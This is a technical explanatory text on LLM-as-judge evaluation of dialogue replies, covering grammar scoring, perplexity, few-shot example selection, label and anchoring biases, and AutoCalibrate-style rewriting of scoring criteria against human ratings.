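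Expected scores, as used in G-Eval, remove most ties. When Vasselli and colleagues used them in place of printed scores, GPT-4o's failure rate on DailyDialog, averaged over the seven kinds of damage, fell from 5% to 1%. UniEval's rate was 3%. Breaking ties at random would have removed at most half of GPT-4o's failures, so its probabilities must have reflected damage that the printed scores did not. The rate also fell from 6% to 3% for GPT-3.5, from 11% to 6% for Llama 2 and from 10% to 6% for Mixtral, but the evidence is weaker for these judges because random tie-breaking could have achieved roughly the same reductions.

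The agreement between GPT-4o's grammar scores and the human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, fell from 0.505 with printed scores to 0.458 with expected scores. G-Eval's tau had also fallen, and the treatment of ties may again explain part of the drop. Two judges with similar correlations can therefore differ considerably in how often they give a damaged reply the higher score.

### Composite scores hide the grammar score

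The failure rates are based on combined scores, of which grammar is only one part. For the GPT models, Vasselli and Watanabe averaged the scores for content, grammar, relevance and overall quality. For UniEval, they gave grammar a weight of 0.2.

Suppose a judge gives the original reply 4 for content, 5 for grammar, 4 for relevance and 4 overall, an average of 4.25. If it gives the shuffled version 2, 5, 2 and 2, the average falls to 2.75 and the judge passes, although its grammar score did not change. A judge that always gives the same grammar score could pass nearly every one of these tests. Conversely, a judge that gives an unpunctuated version 5, 4, 4 and 4 has lowered its grammar score but fails, because the average is still 4.25 and a tie counts as a failure.

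Vasselli and colleagues also looked at the dimensions separately and found that every judge gave ungrammatical replies lower scores for naturalness, which stood in for grammar. However, the prompted judges other than GPT-4o scored replies without punctuation about the same as the originals. Damaged replies also tended to get lower scores for content and relevance, so those dimensions helped judges pass the composite test.

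The seven procedures also leave a gap between replies that lack only a full stop and replies that are a jumble of words. None of them deliberately produces the ordinary mistakes in between, such as "did you tried". The program needs no human annotation, so a team could easily add errors of tense and agreement and record the grammar score separately. The team would still need people to rate some of the damaged replies. Vasselli and colleagues assume that the original is always better, which is doubtful when the only change is a missing full stop in a chat message.

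### Three definitions of good grammar

GPT-4's failures may also reflect its instructions. GPT-4 is told to rate how grammatical the reply is, but the prompt describes the scores in terms of clarity. A 1 means the reply is "confusing, lacks coherence, and is difficult to comprehend", and a 5 means it is exceptionally clear and well organized. The descriptions do not mention tense, agreement, word order or punctuation. A judge that followed them exactly would give a clear but unpunctuated reply a 5 and a shuffled one a 1, which is close to what GPT-4 did.

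*Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores grammar by counting errors instead. The judges rate conversations with chatbots that recommend films and other items. A conversation gets 4 points if the chatbot makes no obvious grammatical errors, and loses a point for each error up to three. More than four errors means 0 points, which leaves exactly four errors without a score. The rubric lists sentence structure, tense, agreement and phrasing, and the judge may ignore punctuation. The score isn't adjusted for length, so a chatbot that writes more has more chances to lose points.

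*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a paper on the diversity of model outputs, uses a stricter prompt. The judge must be "nitpicky" and count spelling mistakes, missing spaces, wrong capitals and stray punctuation as grammar errors. Any non-English text also lowers the grammar score, even if the rest is correct.

The reply "That sound lovely, did you tried the custard tarts?" shows how far these definitions differ. Its meaning is clear, so it deserves a 4 or 5 under Vasselli and Watanabe's prompt. It contains two obvious errors, so it gets 2 out of 4 under Chen and colleagues' rubric. If someone corrects both verbs but deletes all the punctuation, the reply gets full marks for grammar under the error-counting rubric but loses points under the strict prompt.

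Counting errors did not prevent constant scores. Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot that runs on ChatGPT, and Llama-3-70B gave its grammar an average of 4.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00 on one of the two datasets. That dataset has 1,187 conversations per chatbot, and a single 3 would have raised the standard deviation to 0.03, so every conversation must have received a 4. The same judge gave another chatbot, KBRD, an average of 0.36 on that dataset, so it was clearly able to give low grammar scores. ChatGPT's text probably contained few obvious errors. GPT-4o-mini gave the ChatGPT-based chatbot a slightly lower average, 3.91.

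### Whether people and judges rate the same thing

People don't share one definition of grammatical correctness either. The 2023 challenge's definition also covered semantic errors, so a judge that checked only verb forms and word order would disagree with the raters even if it made no mistakes.

Raters also agree less on form than one might expect. Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues trained six professional annotators to rate the Chinese test conversations in that challenge, and the annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 for adequacy but 0.67 for fluency. The crowd workers who rated the English conversations agreed at a level close to random until the organizers limited the work to people they had used before.

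A better definition in the prompt may not help, because judges don't always use it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review, cites evidence that language models often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) tested judges on eight datasets with three prompts: one that asked only for general quality, one that named the criterion, and one that defined the criterion and every score. For the fluency of news summaries, the average Pearson correlations with human ratings were 0.310, 0.314 and 0.312. The judges apparently gave much the same scores whether or not the prompt mentioned fluency.

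Chen and colleagues gave human raters and model judges the same guidelines, which should have brought their ratings closer together. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Agreement on grammar ranged from 0.275 for Ministral-3B to 0.611 for GPT-4o-mini. Only 80 conversations had human ratings, each from a single rater, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed.

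Some judges also had trouble separating grammar from naturalness. The correlation between the two scores was 0.55 for people and 0.78 for Qwen3-14B, even though the judge was instructed not to evaluate grammar when scoring naturalness. Rewriting the criteria, by hand or automatically, can help only if it changes the judge's scores.

### Perplexity as an alternative

Murugadoss and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no rating prompt. *Perplexity* describes how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a reply with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

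$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid \text{context}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. Lower values should go with better text. Perplexity is continuous, so it rarely produces ties.

For criteria concerned with how a text reads, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. The comparison with the prompt that defined every score shows large differences between criteria and datasets:

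| Ratings | Perplexity | Prompt with full definitions |
|---|---|---|
| readability | 0.731 | 0.341 |
| fluency | 0.430 | 0.312 |
| naturalness | 0.274 | 0.466 |
| Topical-Chat dialogues, all criteria | 0.189 | 0.426 |

The average of 0.51 may be too high because it includes harmlessness, for which perplexity had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with human ratings. That figure probably comes from very few items, since any two items with different values give a correlation of 1 or −1. Over the other six criteria the paper lists in this group, perplexity averages 0.47 and the three prompts average between 0.42 and 0.45, so perplexity still has a small advantage.

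On dialogue, perplexity did much worse than prompting. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) offers an explanation: the probability of a sentence depends both on its grammar and on how likely anyone is to express that message. In the simplest case, where a sentence $s$ can express only one message $m$,

$$\log p(s) = \log p(m) + \log p(s \mid m).$$

Suppose one chatbot recommends an obscure museum in flawless English and another recommends custard tarts with a grammar mistake. If the museum is a hundred times less likely as a topic than the tarts, the first reply loses 4.6 in natural log probability. If the mistake makes the wording twenty times less likely, the second reply loses only 3.0, so the flawed reply gets the higher probability. Perplexity adjusts for length, but it still combines the effects of topic and grammar, and it gives better scores to dull replies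 such as "I don't know" that fit almost any conversation.

The message term cancels out when two sentences say the same thing and differ only in grammar, as in what linguists call a *minimal pair*. A reply and its damaged version are roughly such a pair, so comparing their probabilities is a reasonable way to test a model's knowledge of grammar. An ordinary chatbot reply has no second version to compare it with. A team could ask a model to correct each reply and then compare the probabilities of the original and the correction, but the result would depend on how well the model corrects.

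Researchers disagree about how far probabilities reveal grammaticality. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that every model it examined gave the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability on average. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues for the claim in its title by comparing grammatical sentences with ill-formed ones and with rarer but fully grammatical ones, because a low probability might reflect rarity alone. Both positions can be right, since a model can rank matched pairs correctly while its probabilities for unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap.

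*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. Across sentences, the models' probabilities did not reliably separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones, but probes of the models' internal activations did so fairly well. The probe scores correlated only moderately with the probabilities. So a model can contain information about grammar that neither its probabilities nor its printed ratings fully reveal.

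### Asking a model about grammar

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) directly compared the probabilities that models assign to sentences with the models' answers to prompts. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 minimal pairs from a standard test set and a linguistics journal. For each pair, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. They also used eight prompts to ask the model either which of the two sentences was better or whether a single sentence was acceptable.

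Both methods were accurate, but they often failed on different pairs, and Cohen's kappa between their answers was only about 0.25. If each method picked the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs. At the same accuracy, a kappa of 0.25 raises agreement only to 86.5%. Combining the two methods might therefore catch errors that either one misses.

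Comparing probabilities gave more correct answers with models below 70 billion parameters, while prompting gave more with models of 70 billion or above. The results of Murugadoss and colleagues partly fit this pattern. With the small Mistral model, perplexity scored 0.324 and the best prompt 0.311. With Llama 3 70B, the prompt with full definitions scored 0.367 and perplexity 0.295. But that prompt also beat perplexity with Llama 3 8B, so size is not the only factor.

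Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities in particular. The answers predicted a very similar model's probabilities about as well as they predicted the model's own. A model's answer to "Is this sentence grammatical?" is therefore a poor guide to what its probabilities would show, even when both are usually right.

*Explain-then-Process* (2025) found in preliminary tests that models tended to answer "yes" when asked whether a single sentence was grammatical, a further weakness of such questions that resembles the constant score. It therefore showed them both sentences of a pair, in varying order, and made them choose. This prevents models from approving everything, but a dialogue judge usually sees only one reply and has nothing to compare it with.

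### JUDGE-BENCH and newer evidence

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a set of over 70,000 items from 20 datasets with human annotations, and tested 11 models on it in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* They replaced invalid answers with random ratings, a more systematic version of Team 6's random grammar scores. In the published comparison of the six leading models, each model gave at least 98% valid answers, so the replacements had little effect there.

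The cleanest test of grammar in the collection is CoLA, a set of sentences from linguistics publications that the original authors marked as acceptable or not. Mixtral-8x7B and Mixtral-8x22B did best, with kappas of 0.55 and 0.54. GPT-4o, the best model on average across the benchmark, scored only 0.34. These moderate results are more surprising because CoLA had been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. However, the sentences are harder to judge than most chat replies, because linguists write many of them to illustrate subtle rules.

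The benchmark's dialogue results look better, but there raters judged "acceptability" by how plausibly a reply belonged to the conversation. In one example, a speaker talks about playing ball in college, and the other replies that they also like a television show, which is grammatical but out of place. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.69 on DailyDialog and 0.66 on telephone conversations, compared with about 0.8 for a single human rater against the group. Reading these as grammar results would greatly overestimate how well the models judge grammar.

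On Topical-Chat, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.26 over four dimensions, and the best model reached 0.28. G-Eval had reported 0.588 with GPT-4 on conversations from the same source, though with a different prompt and partly different dimensions. Bavaresco and colleagues estimate that a single human rater would correlate at 0.56 with the combined ratings, so noise in the human ratings does not fully explain the low correlations. Asking the models to reason first, adding examples and rewording the prompts did not systematically improve results across the benchmark.

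More recent evidence does not settle whether judges notice grammar errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, the 2026 review, lists grammar among the qualities on which judges of clinical summaries do poorly. In some cases their scores agreed less with experts' than did those of BERTScore, an older metric that measures how close the words of a text are in meaning to those of a reference. Clinical summaries are full of abbreviations and incomplete sentences that doctors accept, so a judge that applies the rules of ordinary prose could misjudge them and still rate chat replies accurately.

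## Choosing rated examples for the prompt

A team with human ratings for some replies can put a few of those replies, along with their ratings, into the judge's prompt. This needs no training and works with closed models. Whether it helps depends on the judge and the examples, especially on how varied their ratings are.

Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, tested this on task-oriented dialogues, in which a user wants an assistant to do something, such as play a song. Some of the dialogues were internal to Amazon, and the rest came from four public collections. People had rated them from 1 to 5 for user satisfaction. The researchers also reduced the ratings to two labels, "defect" for 3 or below and "non-defect" for 4 or 5. The models they tested date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are mainly of historical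 interest.

### Model size and instruction training

On the Amazon data, the zero-shot judges had these rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Model family | Smallest to largest | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 7B, 13B, 30B | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Alpaca | 7B, 13B | 0.47, 0.48 |
| Falcon (instruction-trained) | 7B, 40B | −0.02, 0.41 |

Alpaca is Llama with extra training in following instructions. That training raised the 7B model's correlation from 0.00 to 0.47, while quadrupling Llama's size had no effect on it. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models are better judges, but only the Falcon results clearly support this.

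Llama 7B and 13B labelled every test dialogue a defect. About 67% of the dialogues were defects, so these judges had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1.00. Their F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.80, higher than any other model's in the comparison, including the fine-tuned ones. Only the correlation showed that these judges could not distinguish defects from other dialogues.

### Retrieving similar examples

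A program can choose different examples for each dialogue by looking for similar ones in the annotated set:

1. Convert every annotated dialogue into an embedding (a list of numbers).
2. Convert the dialogue to be judged in the same way.
3. Compare its embedding $a$ with each annotated embedding $b$, usually by cosine similarity, $\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$.
4. Insert the most similar dialogues into the prompt, each followed by its human rating.

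The program has to exclude the dialogue itself, or the judge can simply copy the answer. Jia and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, for the embeddings. They also tried BM25, a search method that skips the embeddings and counts shared words, giving rare words more weight. The judge was Falcon 7B, with one or four examples. Averaged over the four public collections, the results were:

| Examples | Rank correlation | F1, averaged over both labels | Share labelled defects |
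|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.15 | 0.54 | 41% |
| 1 random | 0.23 | 0.43 | 14% |
| 1 by BM25 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 1 by BERT | 0.22 | 0.48 | 19% |
| 4 random | 0.09 | 0.52 | 39% |
| 4 by BM25 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 56% |
| 4 by BERT | −0.02 | 0.50 | 56% |

The last column follows from the recall figures in the paper. By human ratings, 52% of the dialogues were defects.

One example improved the correlation and lowered F1, while four examples chosen by BM25 lowered the correlation and slightly improved F1. The last column explains much of this difference between the two measures. With a single example, the judge found far too few defects, while four similar ones brought the share of defects close to the true figure. Using both labels about as often as people do raises a judge's F1 but not its correlation. The four similar examples therefore seem to have helped Falcon estimate how common defects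 were, but not recognize them.

The lenient judge labelled a fifth of the dialogues as defects, so it was not just copying the example's label. BM25 and BERT choose a new example for each dialogue, and roughly half of those examples were probably defects. A judge that copied their labels would have labelled about half the dialogues as defects.

Jia and colleagues also conclude that choosing examples by similarity beats choosing at random. On average, BM25 did beat random selection, but BERT gave a lower correlation than random selection with both one and four examples. The recall figures suggest test sets of only 50 to 100 dialogues. With so few, the correlation between unrelated scores would have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.14 in each collection, so small differences between selection methods may be due to chance. The researchers suspect that long prompts also overloaded the model.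 In the collection with the longest dialogues, which averaged 26.7 turns, the judge did best with no examples.

### What examples can teach

Examples can show a judge the output format, although models trained to follow instructions rarely need this. Examples also show how people use the scale. If people gave a 4 to a clear reply with one wrong verb, a judge that would have given it a 2 can adjust. Examples can also clarify what a dimension covers. A written definition of grammar may leave unclear whether punctuation counts, but a judge can infer that it doesn't from a chat message that people rated 5 for grammar even though it lacks a full stop.

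None of this works if the examples lack the relevant ratings, which is probably why Gemini's understandability scores stayed constant in the role-play study even with six examples in the prompt.

### Balanced and unbalanced examples

Suppose people have rated the grammar of 100 replies and given 90 of them a 5. If a program draws four examples at random, all four will be 5s about 65% of the time. Choosing examples similar to the conversation being judged hardly changes this, because it finds conversations on the same subject, and the subject doesn't affect how likely a reply is to contain a grammar mistake.

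A simplified model shows how such a set can produce constant scores. Let the judge choose only between 5 and 3, and let the odds depend on the evidence in the reply and on the ratings of the examples:

$$\frac{P(5)}{P(3)} = \text{evidence} \times \frac{n_5 + 1}{n_3 + 1},$$

where $n_5$ and $n_3$ are the numbers of examples with each rating. For a reply without errors, let the evidence favour a 5 by 4 to 1. For "That sound lovely, did you tried the custard tarts?", let it favour a 3 by 4 to 1.

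| Examples in the prompt | Flawed reply: $P(5)$, printed score | Correct reply: $P(5)$, printed score |
|---|---|---|
| four rated 5 | 0.56, prints 5 | 0.95, prints 5 |
| two rated 5, two rated 3 | 0.20, prints 3 | 0.80, prints 5 |

With four examples rated 5 in the prompt, the judge prints 5 for both replies, although its odds for them differ. It prints different scores with the balanced set. In this model, the expected scores would differ with either set, because the examples shift the odds for both replies by the same factor.

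A program can balance the examples by retrieving, at each rating level, the reply most similar to the one being judged, instead of the most similar replies overall. If the annotated set has almost no low ratings, the team first has to collect some, for instance by damaging good replies and asking people to rate them. Balancing can make a judge too harsh, because it makes bad replies seem more common than they are. This would reduce exact agreement with human ratings but would not necessarily change how the judge ranks replies.

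### Measured label bias

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured this bias using Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The judge compared a model's answers to questions about videos with reference answers, and accepted or rejected each one. Only the four examples in the judge's prompt changed between tests, while the 200 answers stayed the same. People accepted 56.5% of those answers.

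| Labels of the four examples | Judge accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three accepted examples, the judge accepted nearly everything. On a second dataset it accepted 83.0% of the answers, while people accepted 63.5%. Exact agreement would not have revealed the problem, because it was 63.5% with the mostly positive examples, which falls between the 59.0% and 65.5% for the two balanced sets.

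Mostly negative examples had no such effect, which the simplified model above does not predict. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance and that positive examples pushed it further. However, with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did, which gives little support for this explanation, and the researchers did not record the probabilities that could have tested it. The mostly positive set also contained a different mix of question types. The result is a good reason to check the balance of examples in a prompt, but it comes from one mostly positive set and one judge, and the study did not test rating scales.

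Even with balanced examples, results can depend on which ones are chosen. When Ahmad and colleagues used a single example, the share of answers accepted ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five random draws. The model that wrote the answers also saw the example, so the variation did not come from the judge alone. A team that sees an improvement with one set of examples should test several others before attributing it to the method.

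### How many examples, and which ones

Huynh, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*, compared examples picked by hand with random and retrieved ones. For each quality, they picked three dialogues with a wide range of ratings and used the same three for every item. The judges were two sizes of TNLGv2, a model without instruction training, and the test data was FED, a collection of 124 open-ended conversations. The table gives rank correlations averaged over 9 qualities of single replies and 11 qualities of whole dialogues:

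| Judge and task | Picked by hand | Random | Retrieved by BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, single replies | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 530B, single replies | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 6.7B, whole dialogues | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 530B, whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Examples with varied ratings did best in three of the four rows. For whole dialogues, the largest model did worse with similar examples than with random ones. The varied ratings may not explain all of the advantage, since people picking examples by hand may also choose clearer cases.

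Huynh and colleagues conclude that similar examples help with qualities a model judges poorly, while examples with varied ratings help with qualities it judges well. Relevance fits this rule, since the smaller model's correlation was 0.21 with hand-picked examples and 0.39 with retrieved ones. Fluency, the quality closest to grammar, is an exception. Both models judged it poorly but did slightly better with the hand-picked examples. The 530B model still reached only 0.195, so no choice of examples made it a useful judge of fluency.

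In a second experiment, the 530B model answered whether a reply was good, and the probability of "yes" served as the score. When BM25 retrieved examples with similar contexts, the average correlation over eight datasets rose from 0.34 with 4 examples to 0.40 with 8 and 0.43 with 12. With random examples, it rose only from 0.33 to 0.35 and 0.36, so more examples helped mainly when they were similar. On emotional conversations, however, the correlation fell from 0.19 to 0.11 as the number of retrieved examples grew.

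Instruction training again mattered more than examples. Flan-T5, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks, averaged 0.47 with no examples, higher than the 530B model's average with twelve. Four examples raised Flan-T5's average to 0.51, a smaller gain than ChatGPT made with two examples in later tests by Plátek and colleagues.

### Reasons before or after the score

A prompt can also ask the judge to explain its score. The explanation can influence the score only if it comes first, because a language model writes from left to right.

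Jia and colleagues tested Falcon 7B on Amazon dialogues, 59% of which were defects, with the rating either before or after the analysis. When the rating came first, the judge labelled almost every dialogue a defect. It recognized 1% of the satisfactory dialogues, and its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.10. When the analysis came first, it recognized 39% of them, and the correlation rose to 0.23. Ratings given before the analysis also often failed to match the reasons that followed.

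The order may not explain the whole gain, because only the analysis-first prompt told the judge to consider the user's goal, the user's feedback, and the system's response and feedback. Both prompts gave the same definitions of the five ratings.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, mainly varied whether the model gave its score before or after its reasons. They had GPT models rate 25 sets of model-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 when it gave reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first. Without any reasons it averaged 3.13, so adding reasons after the score made little difference. The November version averaged 7.54 and 7.69 for the two orders, with no advantage for either. When the researchers removed special rules from the prompt for one set of dialogues, such as an instruction to weigh the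 number of issues more than their impact, the differences between the orders shrank.

Every set contained at least one known problem, so the higher scores may have been more accurate, but the study did not collect human ratings to check this. Giving reasons first made GPT-4 harsher and Falcon more lenient, so changing the order does not reliably correct a judge in a particular direction. Giving reasons first also makes expected scores less informative.

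### Other uses of the same ratings

A team can also use its human ratings to fine-tune the judge, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. Jia and colleagues did this with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, on a smaller and a larger set of Amazon dialogues:

| Model | Before | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 13B | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
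| Alpaca 7B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The figures are rank correlations with human ratings. After fine-tuning on the larger set, the four models performed almost equally well, although two had started at zero. The two Llama models gained far more from fine-tuning than Falcon 7B had gained from examples in the prompt. But Alpaca 7B and Falcon 40B gained only 0.14 to 0.20, less than the 0.23 that Falcon 7B had gained from a single example on two of the public collections. The researchers tested the examples only with Falcon 7B and on other data, so they did not compare the two methods directly.

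Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, directly compared putting examples in the prompt with statistical correction, which leaves the prompt alone and fits the judge's output to human ratings. They put up to 80 rated items into GPT-4o-mini's prompt and fitted the correction to the same items. The examples improved the judge slightly, and the correction improved it more. They ran this test with only one judge and one split of the data because long prompts are expensive. Cost also favours the correction, since a prompt with 80 examples makes every later rating more expensive.

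Newer models have less to learn from examples than a Llama model that labels every dialogue a defect. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes a judge for a chemistry assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five experts and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored answers to 30 questions on four dimensions. Even before it had any examples, the judge never differed from the experts' majority by more than one step on a three-step scale.

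The remaining differences were mostly in strictness. On completeness, the judge was harsher than the experts in all seven cases where they disagreed. In four of these, the assistant had left a column out of a table, and in two of those four, an expert had noticed the omission but still rated the answer complete. A rated example can show a judge this kind of tolerance.

Granqvist and colleagues then drew examples from 20 of the questions and tested the judge on the other 10. The final prompt contained eight examples. Their alignment measure gives 1 for identical scores, 0.5 for scores one step apart and 0 for scores two steps apart. It rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Ten questions rated on four dimensions give 40 scores to compare, so the gain amounts to five fewer one-step disagreements. A different choice of ten questions could easily have given a larger or smaller gain, or none.

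Disagreements on completeness also fell from seven to five, but that count covers all 30 questions, including those that supplied the examples, so the judge's prompt may have contained the experts' scores for some of the questions it was judging. For relevance and clarity, the experts' majority score was never negative, so the examples could not show the judge an answer that deserved a negative score.

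### Earlier scores in the prompt

A prompt can also contain a score by accident. In systems that revise a text until a judge accepts it, the record of the last attempt often stays in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, with scores from 0 to 5. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was in fact a random number below 4.

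Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when the prompt included this record. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The exact score in the record had less effect than one might expect. Without the record, GPT-4.1 had a 93% chance of starting its score for one creative text with a 5. With the record, it almost always started with a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Adding a record to the prompt can therefore move a judge from one near-constant score to another. The record contained more than the score, so the experiment does not isolate the score's effect.

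Instructions did not reliably reduce the record's effect. On one summarization task, the record lowered GPT-4.1's average score by 0.43. The drop was 0.63 when the prompt required step-by-step analysis and 0.46 when it told the judge to ignore the record. On a message classification task, however, the instruction did help. An incorrect earlier label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but when the prompt told the model to ignore the label, accuracy was 74.4% with or without it.

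Kapetanovic and colleagues studied earlier scores for the same text, so their results don't show that rated examples of other texts cause the same shift. But a rated example can be an earlier draft of the reply being judged. If the annotated set contains such a draft, a similarity search will probably rank it first and put its score into the prompt. A program can prevent this by excluding all versions of the reply from the search and deleting any earlier score from the conversation before passing it to the judge.

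## Rewriting the scoring criteria against human ratings

A team can also use its human ratings to improve the judge's instructions without putting any rated examples into the final prompt. The team usually rewrites the criteria, the part of the prompt that describes what deserves a high or a low score. This is a form of *prompt calibration*, changing the prompt until the judge's scores agree better with an annotated set, a small collection of items that people have rated.

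Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, automated this with a method called AutoCalibrate. It searches for the criteria text $C$ that gives the highest correlation with human ratings:

$$\hat C = \arg\max_{C} \; f\big(\{(\hat s_i(C),\, s_i) : i \in D^*\}\big).$$

Here $D^*$ is the annotated set, $s_i$ is the human rating of item $i$, $\hat s_i(C)$ is the judge's score when the prompt contains $C$, and $f$ is a correlation coefficient. Because $C$ is text, it can't be calculated from a formula, so GPT-4 writes candidates for $C$ and a program tests them.

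### How AutoCalibrate searches

1. **Draft.** The program draws a few rated items at random and prompts GPT-4 to infer the criteria that would explain the ratings. It repeats this with other items, using between 4 and 16 per prompt. The settings for news summaries give 60 drafts per dimension.
2. **Score.** GPT-4 rates the annotated set with each draft in its prompt. The program correlates these scores with the human ratings and keeps the best drafts.
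3. **Refine.** For each remaining draft, the program collects items on which the judge and people strongly disagreed. It shows GPT-4 one, two or four of them and requests a revision.
4. **Choose.** The program scores the revisions in the same way and returns the best of all the candidates.

The method needs only the model's written output, so it works with closed models, and people can read and edit the resulting criteria. They should do both, because the search selects any wording that predicts the human ratings. When GPT-4 refined the fluency criteria for one set of summaries, it added that a summary should use the right genre and format, such as prose rather than bullet points, and the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.64. The fluency criteria for another set also require the summary to retain the article's key information. If raters let general quality influence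 their fluency ratings, the criteria will include it too, which helps predict the ratings but makes the score a worse measure of grammar alone.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of news summaries, two of sentences generated from structured data, and two about invented facts in summaries. None of the tasks was to rate a reply in a conversation. The closest were the sentences from structured data, which come from research on spoken dialogue systems. The table gives average rank correlations with human ratings:

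| Task | GPT-4 without criteria | AutoCalibrate |
|---|---|---|
| summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.578 | 0.638 |
| summaries (SummEval) | 0.493 | 0.529 |
| sentences from structured data | 0.344 | 0.382 |
| invented facts | 0.643 | 0.703 |

For fluency, the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.640 on NewsRoom and from 0.440 to 0.487 on SummEval.

The baseline prompt had no criteria, so these gains don't show how much calibrated criteria improve on ones a person could write in ten minutes. G-Eval, whose prompt does define the dimension, had already reached 0.514 on SummEval with GPT-4, only 0.015 less than AutoCalibrate. On NewsRoom, about 60% of the gain came before the refinement step.

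The paper's list of settings includes the number of examples in each drafting prompt (8 to 12 were enough) but not the size of the annotated set. The program uses that same set to draft, filter, refine and choose the criteria. If the reported correlations include those items, they are somewhat too high.

### One round on a grammar prompt

Suppose a judge gives every reply a 5 for grammar. The team has eight replies with human ratings, and the judge scores them with the current prompt (A) and three candidate criteria:

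- A: rate the grammatical correctness from 1 to 5.
- B: give a 5 unless errors make the reply hard to understand.
- C: take off a point for each wrong verb form and more for scrambled word order, but ignore punctuation and capitals.
- D: take off a point for every error, including punctuation and capitals.

| Reply | People | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That sounds lovely, did you try the custard tarts? | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
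| lisbon is great in spring | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| That sound lovely, did you tried the custard tarts? | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| I've never been, but I'd love to go. | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| My sister don't like flying. | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Tarts you custard the did? | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| same here | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| How long did you stayed? | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Rank correlation** | | undefined | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
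| **Exact agreement** | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The program keeps C. C's scores differ from the human ratings only on the reply "My sister don't like flying", so the refinement prompt shows GPT-4 this reply with both ratings, and GPT-4 adds a sentence about verbs that don't agree with their subject. If the judge now gives the reply a 4 and its other scores stay the same, the correlation is 1.00. That proves little, because GPT-4 wrote the added sentence to fit one of the eight replies.

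The undefined correlation for A can break the search. In Python, every ordering comparison with "nan" is false, so the built-in `max` function returns "nan" if it comes first in the list, where the current prompt's correlation often is. NumPy's `argmax` picks "nan" wherever it appears. A program that doesn't handle this case would therefore keep A and discard C. Replacing an undefined correlation with 0 solves this, because any candidate with a positive correlation then ranks higher.

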